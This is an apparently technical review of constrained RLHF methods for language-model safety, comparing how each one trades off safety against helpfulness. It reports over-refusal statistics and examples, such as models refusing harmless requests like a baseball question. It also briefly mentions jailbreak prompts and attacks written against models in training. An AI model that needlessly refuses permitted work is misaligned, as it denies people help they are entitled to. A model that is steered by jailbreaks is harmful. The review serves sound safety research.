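Llama 2's switch used the same threshold throughout training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead set a limit on average harm and adjusted the weight of the harm score during training, raising it while the model was over the limit and lowering it once the model was under. The Peking University team released the method in 2023, and it has since become a common baseline for work on safety limits.

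### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they never had to decide which mattered more. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, an answer that starts to lay out the planning ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

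Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference for the first-round answers to measure the benefit of separating helpfulness from safety. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If guessing gives 50% agreement, the separate questions produced roughly 40% to 60% more agreement beyond chance than the overall question. The researchers' spot checks approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

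A model trained with PPO on the overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. This comparison is weaker evidence for separate labels than the agreement figures are, because the PPO run also had no cost model and no limit.

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harm labels train a cost model, $C$, whose score rises with harm. It minimises

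$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, $y_l$ is the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first part is the usual comparison loss. The second part pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it: an unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Zero then marks the border between safe and unsafe on every prompt.

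Dai and colleagues also trained a cost model without the loss term that uses the workers' safety labels. It matched only 55.4% of those labels, close to chance, compared with 95.62% for the full model in the first round. It also ranked answers less accurately (69.5% against 74.47%). In another ablation, they used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. The cost model therefore seems to need both the labels, which set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, and the comparisons, which rank answers on either side of it.

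### How the multiplier rises and falls

Dai and colleagues started from a strict aim: the most helpful model that never gives an answer with a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they put the limit on the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d=3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

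A standard way to handle such a limit is to add it to the objective with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R+\lambda J_C\big]$$

Training alternates between two updates. One changes the model to raise the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The other changes the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

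When the model is over the limit, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises; otherwise $\lambda$ falls. Updating the logarithm of $\lambda$ keeps $\lambda$ above zero, and $\alpha$ controls how fast it changes.

The table uses the settings from the third round of training (a limit of −3, a starting multiplier of 1 and $\alpha=0.04$), but the average costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | $J_C$ | New multiplier | Weight on cost |
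|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.35 | 57% |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | 1.05 | 51% |

The last column is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ because Safe RLHF divides the objective by $1+\lambda$ to stop a large multiplier from inflating the updates. At the second update, the average cost has fallen from 2 to −1, but the multiplier still rises because −1 is above the limit. In real runs the multiplier responds more slowly, because Safe RLHF estimates the cost with a moving average.

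At any point in training, Safe RLHF optimizes a weighted sum of reward and cost. With the multiplier $\lambda$ at 1.35, an unsafe answer with a reward of 6 and a cost of 2 scores 3.30, while a safe answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 scores 2.35. The unsafe answer scores higher until $\lambda$ passes 1.67, and the method does not have to raise $\lambda$ that far if the average cost is already acceptable.

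### The adaptive multiplier against fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven runs that kept the weight on cost fixed, at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still improved both less than Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier did. To keep the comparison fair, they chose the best checkpoint of every run in the same way, partly by human evaluation on a small test set.

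The reason for the adaptive run's advantage is not obvious. If the multiplier settled at some value, the best model under the limit would also be best for a weighted sum with that value as its fixed weight. The advantage must come either from landing on a weight that the seven runs missed (such as one between 2 and 5, a wide gap) or from changing the weight during training. The experiment doesn't show which. Safe RLHF also has settings to tune. Dai and colleagues changed the limit and the multiplier's starting value and learning rate between rounds.

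Over three rounds, the method made Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, both safer and more helpful. The share of answers that human reviewers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo ratings rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80% against the original. Each round also added new prompts and labels, including attacks that the researchers wrote against the latest model, so the multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

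The evaluation prompts came from the 14 harm categories, public datasets and those attacks. Dai and colleagues did not report over-refusal, but they did notice responses between compliance and refusal. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but still discussed suitable knives and guns.

### Safety compensation

When a safety limit applies to the average across prompts, very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others, and more training does not fix this. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this weakness "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

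In one example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe.

| Model | Cost on prompt 1 | Cost on prompt 2 | Average cost | Average of costs above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| More cautious on prompt 1 | −16 | 5 | −5.5 | 2.5 |
| Safe on both | −4 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 |

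The original and the model that is safe on both prompts have the same average cost, so Safe RLHF's limit can't distinguish them. In both cases the multiplier falls and training shifts towards helpfulness. The more cautious model has the lowest average cost, although it has only added caution to an answer that was already safe. Lowering the limit to −3, as Dai and colleagues did in later rounds, would rule out the original and the model that is safe on both prompts, but admit the more cautious one.

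Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost made the model no safer, but training with a limit on each answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, counts only the costs above zero. Leaving out the KL penalty, the model maximises

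$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big]$$

and the weight grows by $\alpha$ times the average of $\max(C,0)$ after each batch. It never falls, because a safe answer adds zero instead of a negative number. Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control.

RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on the safe ones with the helpfulness reward alone. For the unsafe ones, it combines reward and cost, with weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Helpfulness makes up half of an unsafe answer's training signal at $\lambda=1$ and a tenth at $\lambda=9$. As $\lambda$ grows, RePO approaches the rule that Llama 2 used on untagged prompts, which was to score safe answers on helpfulness and unsafe ones on safety.

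This should also help reduce over-refusal, because extra caution brings no benefit once an answer is safe, so a vague refusal with a cost of −16 has no advantage over a useful answer with a cost of −1.

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains a model for safety and helpfulness in sequence. The change in helpfulness is measured in reward-model points relative to the starting model.

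| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
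| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's Llama model illustrates safety compensation. Its average cost is nearly 7 points below zero, yet the same cost model rates 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO reduces that share to under 9% and keeps helpfulness about the same.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding negative costs, though Peng and colleagues call it an ablation of that step, because RePO also replaces a multiplier that can fall with one that can't. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with an already published Safe RLHF model, so the training runs differed in other ways too. The Llama rows are better evidence because Peng and colleagues trained all of those models themselves. The helpfulness and cost columns come from the same reward and cost models used to train RePO. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, though on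 a different mix of prompts, and still ranked RePO first by a wide margin.

### SafeDPO forbids unsafe answers by reordering pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) returns to the strict aim of allowing no unsafe answers, which Dai and colleagues gave up. It reaches that aim without a reward model, a cost model or reinforcement learning.

The derivation starts by changing the reward:

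$$r_c(x,y)=\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective weights each answer's probability under the starting model by $e^{r_c/\beta}$. An unsafe answer has $r_c = -\infty$, so its weight is zero and the ideal model never gives it. Safe answers are weighted by helpfulness, as before. This requires the starting model to have some chance of answering each prompt safely, which it normally has because it can refuse.

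The infinite penalty is less extreme than it looks. Kim and colleagues show that a finite penalty of

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

keeps the ideal model's chance of an unsafe answer at or below $\epsilon$, if the starting model answers safely with a probability of at least $\delta$. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model is safe only 1% of the time. A penalty of 2.15 is then enough to bring unsafe answers down to one in a thousand.

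The next step uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r_c(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. DPO can then raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without ever calculating a reward. But the pairs must reflect $r_c$, whereas the workers' preferences reflect only helpfulness. Kim and colleagues close that gap by editing the pairs:

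- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair goes.

The swap follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a safe answer a 100% chance of beating an unsafe one with a reward of minus infinity. Two unsafe answers both have that reward, so the formula cannot rank them.

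Kim and colleagues prove that training on the edited pairs has the same optimal solution as the strict problem. Actual training doesn't fully reach that solution, so the trained model can still give unsafe answers. Because pairs in which both answers are unsafe are dropped, the model also learns nothing from a prompt with no safe answer in the data, much as it learns nothing under a hard gate when every sampled answer fails.

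### SafeDPO's results and its one added setting

A cost model rated 97.2% of SafeDPO's answers safe on about 3,000 test prompts from the public PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset. The figure stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% across models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. SafeDPO's main model scored 4.86 on a helpfulness scale where the starting model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness pairs scores 10.

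The price shows more clearly on XSTest, with its 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Over-refusal here includes partial refusals.

| Method | Over-refusal | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness pairs | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness pairs | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

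SafeDPO gave 31 fewer unsafe answers than Safe RLHF but refused 23 more harmless requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad the 31 answers were and how often real users ask borderline questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict ban, which fits the results, but they did not test a softer version of the method on XSTest.

The "unsafe winners removed" row shows an ablation that deletes every pair in which workers preferred an unsafe answer, without swapping any. On the main test set, this raised safety compliance only from 38.6% to 50.5%. Most of the safety gain seems to come from swapping, which teaches the model to avoid unsafe answers, while deletion only stops rewarding them.

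SafeDPO adds one setting, $\Delta$, which strengthens training on pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. For these pairs, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m-\Delta)$, where $m$ measures how far the model has already shifted towards the winner. Without $\Delta$, the gradient with respect to $m$ shrinks quickly, falling to about 5% of its maximum size at $m=3$. With $\Delta=10$, it is still 99.9% of the maximum at that point. The ideal solution doesn't change, because it already gives the unsafe answer zero probability.

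Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO with $\Delta$ set to 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Safety compliance was high at all of these values, and SafeDPO was already comparable to Safe RLHF at $\Delta=0$. Helpfulness got worse at $\Delta=50$, probably because the push against unsafe answers then hardly ever fades, which can make a model's text degenerate.

They also added $\Delta$ to ordinary DPO.

| Training pairs | Safety compliance, $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=10$ | Helpfulness, $\Delta=0$ | $\Delta=10$ |
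|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 38.6% | 51.6% | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Unsafe winners removed | 50.5% | 62.1% | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Harmlessness | 76.8% | 93.9% | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Kim and colleagues describe these gains as modest and attribute most of the improvement to the reordering. That seems right for the first two rows, but $\Delta$ matters more than they suggest. In the harmlessness row, it more than tripled helpfulness and added 17 points of safety compliance, which brought plain DPO within about 3 points of SafeDPO on safety.

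Five human annotators found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. They rated 43% of the starting model's answers safe and 86.8% helpful. Annotators were instructed to ignore safety when rating helpfulness, so a detailed answer to a harmful request counted as helpful. Part of the drop in helpfulness is therefore due to the model no longer giving such answers.

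The human ratings also show a problem with automatic scoring. When Kim and colleagues scored the models with near-copies of the reward and cost models used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO got 1.3. That lead disappeared when other judges scored the models. Peng and colleagues used those same reward and cost models to train and evaluate RePO, so their GPT-4 results are more trustworthy than their cost-model results.

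### HC-RLHF tests the finished model before release

None of these methods checks whether the finished model meets its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add that check. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. Afterwards it scores the model's answers to them and calculates a cautious estimate of the average cost:

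$$U=\bar{C}+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost on $m$ held-out prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-test. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The method has at most a $\delta$ chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit.

Suppose the average cost is −0.3, the standard deviation is 8, $\delta$ is 10% and the limit is zero. The model passes with 4,000 held-out prompts, where $U$ is −0.14, but fails with 400, where $U$ is 0.21, because there is too little evidence that its true average cost is below zero. HC-RLHF also adds a safety margin to the limit during training to make a pass more likely. This margin grows with the spread of the costs.

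The guarantee covers only the average, so it does not rule out safety compensation. A model that scores −10 on half of all prompts and 5 on the other half would easily pass the 4,000-prompt test, with a $U$ of −2.35. Chittepu and colleagues also point out that the guarantee assumes the prompts don't change after release, an assumption attackers can deliberately violate.

A more basic problem is that they trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the term in Dai and colleagues' loss that ties the zero point to the safety labels. The model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and moving it could turn a pass into a fail. Restoring the term should mostly fix this.

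In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta$ at 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but every model passed the final test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one. In a separate experiment with one run per limit, Safe RLHF failed to meet limits of −9 and −12 that HC-RLHF met. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of 100 cases (15% ties) and more harmless in 46% (25% ties). The margin added during training must explain those wins, since the final test doesn't change the model.

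The method counts "No Solution Found" as a safe result. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a developer who gets this result might use the base model instead, but a base model can be much less safe than a model that narrowly failed the safety test.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF uses a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the moving multiplier. They maximise

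$$J_R-\lambda\max(J_C,0)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$, where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The formula resembles RePO's but puts the maximum around the average instead of around each answer. Pandit and colleagues say plainly that their limit holds "in expectation (not per-sample)", because they expect a limit on every answer to make training brittle. When the average is under the limit, the penalty switches off completely, even if some answers are unsafe.

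Their theorem states that if rewards are no larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\epsilon$ of the limit. With a maximum reward of 10 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, that means a weight of 200. (If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large.) In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate weight by experiment, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the models they trained.

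They also change the cost model, training it as a plain classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that comparisons distort the scale. Five answers to one prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push the least safe of several harmless answers above zero. Their classifier gives costs between 0 and 1, which happens to limit safety compensation, because no answer can score −10, and if the average cost is at most 0.1, at most 20% of answers can score 0.5 or more.

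Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it rated as unsafe an answer that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith. It marked only 94 of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF as safe. The new classifier marked 786 as safe, and a human expert agreed with 714 of those. But Peng and colleagues found that a public Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.6% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. Different prompts seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, but a mismatch in the threshold or sign of the scores might.

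On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred Certifiable Safe RLHF to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, Certifiable Safe RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. Certifiable Safe RLHF's own cost model scored these answers, so the human comparison is more reliable. The two methods differ in both the penalty and the cost model, so neither test shows what the fixed penalty contributes.

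### Staying under the limit throughout training

A Lagrange multiplier reacts only after the model has crossed the limit, so a model may break it many times before training ends. SafeX-RLHF, introduced by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, requires every model used during training to stay within the limit. This requirement matters when people read or use answers from a partly trained model.

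Their method starts from a model that is already within the limit and maximises

$$J_R+\eta\log(\text{margin})$$

where the margin is the distance left before the limit and $\eta$ is a small constant. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero. In effect, safety has a weight of $\eta$ divided by the margin. With $\eta=0.1$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. It rises before the model crosses the limit, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier rises afterwards. The method also estimates the margin cautiously and never takes a step that could use up more than half of it.

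Chen and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with only eight adjustable parameters. A comparison method based on multipliers broke the limit at 43.5% of its training steps, while the new method never did. Helpfulness started at 2.39 and reached 2.74 with the new method and 2.94 with the multipliers. Some of that gap came from steps that broke the limit. The multiplier method averaged 2.86 over the steps that stayed within it.

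Certainty at every step requires a lot of feedback. With the reported settings, 300 training steps used about 157 million simulated yes-or-no judgements to adjust eight parameters. The theory also predicts that the number of judgements grows steeply with the number of parameters, so the method is far from practical for a full-sized chat model.

### Which of these methods is a veto?

The model with costs of −10 and 5 is a convenient test. The table assumes a limit of zero.

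| Method | What the limit covers | Response to costs of −10 and 5 | Is it a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average over prompts | Lowers the weight on cost | No, a weighted sum with a moving weight |
| RePO | Each answer | Penalises the second answer | Nearly, once the penalty is large |
| SafeDPO | Each answer in the training pairs | Ranks any safe answer above the second | Yes, in the training data |
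| HC-RLHF | Average of the finished model | Releases the model, given enough test prompts | Yes, on the release of the whole model |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average over prompts | Applies no penalty | No, a penalty on the average |
| SafeX-RLHF | Average of each model run in training | Allows the model | Yes, on whole models during training |

Only RePO and SafeDPO act on individual unsafe answers. RePO is stricter than a limit on every prompt, which is how Peng and colleagues describe it. A limit on each prompt would average the costs of the answers a model might give, so nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 would pass, whereas RePO penalises the one with a cost of 10.

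## OpenAI's move from added rule scores to multiplied scores

In 2024, OpenAI described a reward that adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, as Safe RLHF does at any given moment in training. In August 2025, it described one that multiplies the two. The added reward can come close to a veto, and OpenAI examined its components one by one, which it has not done for the multiplied reward.

### Yes-or-no statements about an answer

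Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, set out to replace most human safety labels with a language model's judgements. Human labels go out of date when the safety rules change, and annotators have to guess when their instructions are vague. In one experiment, annotators who ranked answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used the method since GPT-4's launch.

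The method first sorts prompts by the response they call for. A request for criminal advice calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who talks about self-harm should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings and gently suggests seeking help. Everything else calls for an answer, including borderline requests such as classifying a hateful text.

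Mu and colleagues then wrote 21 statements that can be true or false of an answer, for example that it contains an apology, judges the user or includes disallowed content. A language model, called the grader, replies yes or no to each relevant statement, and the probability it gives to "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1. The statements are narrow because, in OpenAI's experience, language models are better at spotting an apology than at rating an answer against a long set of instructions. For the grader, Mu and colleagues chose a model trained only for helpfulness, not safety, because it was more precise at labelling disallowed content.

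The total reward is a sum:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, and $w_i$ is its weight, which can be negative. Mu and colleagues compute some of the $\phi_i$ by multiplying the probabilities of related statements. These products estimate how likely an answer is to fall into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed, and each class has its own weight.

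### How a hinge loss sets the weights

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers of known quality. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four. If the prompt called for a hard refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a lecture, and one answer with the disallowed content. The fit then minimises the average of

$$\max\big(0,\;1-[R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)]\big)$$

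over all pairs in which $y_a$ should outrank $y_b$. This is a hinge loss. It is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the better answer trails by two points, the loss is 3, and the fit changes the weights to close the gap.

Once the preferred response in every pair leads by one point, widening the gap no longer reduces the loss. Mu and colleagues also penalised large weights, as strongly as they could without causing more ranking errors. OpenAI wanted a rule score just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences, so that the helpfulness model's score could still reflect things like writing style.

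Suppose the helpfulness model gives a refusal 1 point and a bomb recipe 3 points, and the only statement is "contains disallowed content". The loss reaches zero when that statement's weight is −3.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Probability of disallowed content | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bomb recipe from the fitting data | 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| More helpful bomb recipe | 5 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
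| Recipe the grader is unsure about | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

For the pair in the fitting data, the sum gives the same result as a veto, but the other two recipes still score higher than the refusal. Each probability is at most 1, so the weights limit how much the rule score can subtract, whereas the helpfulness score has no fixed upper limit. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, so it may well find some that the fitting data did not cover.

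On answers similar to the fitting data, the helpfulness model alone could not separate perfect refusals from disallowed content. With the rule score added, a worse answer outranked the ideal refusal in only 0.28% of comparisons on prompts that called for a hard refusal. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because each type of response has at most 23 weights. About 300 prompts per type were enough for a low error rate.

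### An F1 score of 97.1 against 91.7

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. One was trained only on helpfulness data. Another added comparisons from annotators who knew the safety rules well, and the third added Rule-Based Rewards. OpenAI researchers judged the models' responses to 283 prompts that should be answered and 70 that should be refused, without knowing which model wrote each response.

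| Training | Safety compliance | Answers without over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it gives equal weight to unsafe answers and needless refusals. The model with no safety data scores higher (97.1) than the one with human safety data (91.7), a ranking few developers would accept. Its lead comes entirely from less over-refusal.

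The safety gap was wider on harder prompts. Mu and colleagues tested the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2 rated 4.8% of the rule-trained model's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the model trained on human safety data. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the human data, despite the over-refusal.

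The first version of that baseline refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set. OpenAI traced this to the comparison data, in which only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The reward model had therefore seen three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and it scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up 1% of its training data. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by inserting refusals by hand. The table shows the repaired model, which still refused to discuss how to steal a base in baseball.

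A rule score avoids this failure because it penalises needless refusals whether or not the comparisons included any. When Mu and colleagues added the rule score to the overcautious reward model, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized trained model.

### What happens when parts of the rule score change

The ablations all used the medium-sized model, which took about 0.5% as much computing power to train as the large one. Mu and colleagues first varied the size of the grader. The largest grader got 93.6% of the yes-or-no judgements right, and the smallest got 43.8%. As the grader shrank, safety compliance stayed about constant but over-refusal got worse.

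The ranking errors explain why. With the smallest grader, a worse answer outranked the ideal one in 5% of comparisons on prompts that called for a hard refusal, but in 33% on prompts that called for an answer. With the largest grader, the figures were 0.3% and 1.5%. (A grader that gets fewer than half its judgements right can still be useful, presumably because the fitted weights correct for consistent mistakes.) In these results, then, a bad safety judge hurt helpfulness more than safety. A designer who turns such a judge into a hard veto could miss this problem, because the usual safety tests would not reveal it.

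The mix of training prompts also affected the results, even with the reward unchanged. By default, Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts that called for a hard refusal and prompts that called for an answer. Changing that ratio produced a clear trade-off between safety compliance and over-refusal. Using more prompts that called for a soft refusal improved the style of those refusals without worsening the other measures.

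They also removed or replaced whole parts of the method. The figures below come from the automated evaluation. (The published table of raw results has the two column headings the wrong way round for these rows; the order here follows the paper's text.)

| Version | Safety compliance | Answers without over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| No rule score, but same example answers | 89.2% | 95.6% |
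| No helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| No safety examples before reinforcement learning | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Human safety data instead | 99.3% | 75.3% |

Removing the rule score lowered safety compliance by 5 points and over-refusal by 2 points. A model with neither the rule score nor the example answers reached 84.9% safety compliance, so about half of the method's safety gain came from the example answers.

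Removing the helpfulness score had surprisingly little effect. Over-refusal rose by 2.4 points, which is within the noise, given standard errors of more than a point on each figure. The training still discouraged the model from refusing everything. On harmless prompts, the rules count a complete answer as desired and a refusal as a fault, and the helpfulness model still scored all the prompts unrelated to safety.

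The larger hand-set weights, the closest thing in the paper to a veto, put a disallowed answer 20 points below an ideal one, compared with 2 points for the smaller weights. Compared with the full method, the larger weights removed about three-quarters of the remaining unsafe answers and nearly doubled over-refusal, from 6.3% to 12.3%. They also multiplied the reward for good style by ten, so the penalty on unsafe content may not explain all of the change. None of the runs replaced the sum with a gate or a product.

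### The weakness of sorting prompts first

Rule-Based Rewards score a response by whether it is the kind the prompt calls for, so a mislabelled prompt can lead them to reward the wrong kind. Mu and colleagues labelled prompts with a classifier. Human labellers agreed with it on 85% of the prompts it marked as deserving an answer and on 90% of those it marked for a hard refusal.

The rules for a hard refusal also don't allow a partial answer. An ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement that the model can't help. Offering an alternative or pointing the user to professional help counts as a fault.

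OpenAI later trained o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, to think through its written safety rules before answering, but o3 still had to choose between a full answer and a refusal. Yuan and colleagues show how easily the wording of a request can change that choice. o3 calculated the currents and listed the components when the pyrotechnics question was in neutral technical language, but refused outright when the same request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Both prompts ask for the same information, so at least one of the responses must be wrong.

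### Safe-completion training

Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request is. OpenAI introduced this two-stage method with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Yuan and colleagues present it as the next step after Rule-Based Rewards.

In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt along with the relevant safety rules and an instruction to consult them. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something constructive. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the prompt alone. Earlier refusal training used the same process and filter, but its instructions allowed only an answer or a refusal.

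The reinforcement-learning stage uses the product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the rules, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline, low-severity violations. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. It is high if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by offering a safer alternative or clearly explaining why the model won't go further. A good redirection can therefore earn a high reward, whereas it lost points under the older rules for hard refusals.

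OpenAI also rewrote some of the safety rules. Its old rules on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse any prompt that sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new rules, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should still decline, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

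### What the product rewards

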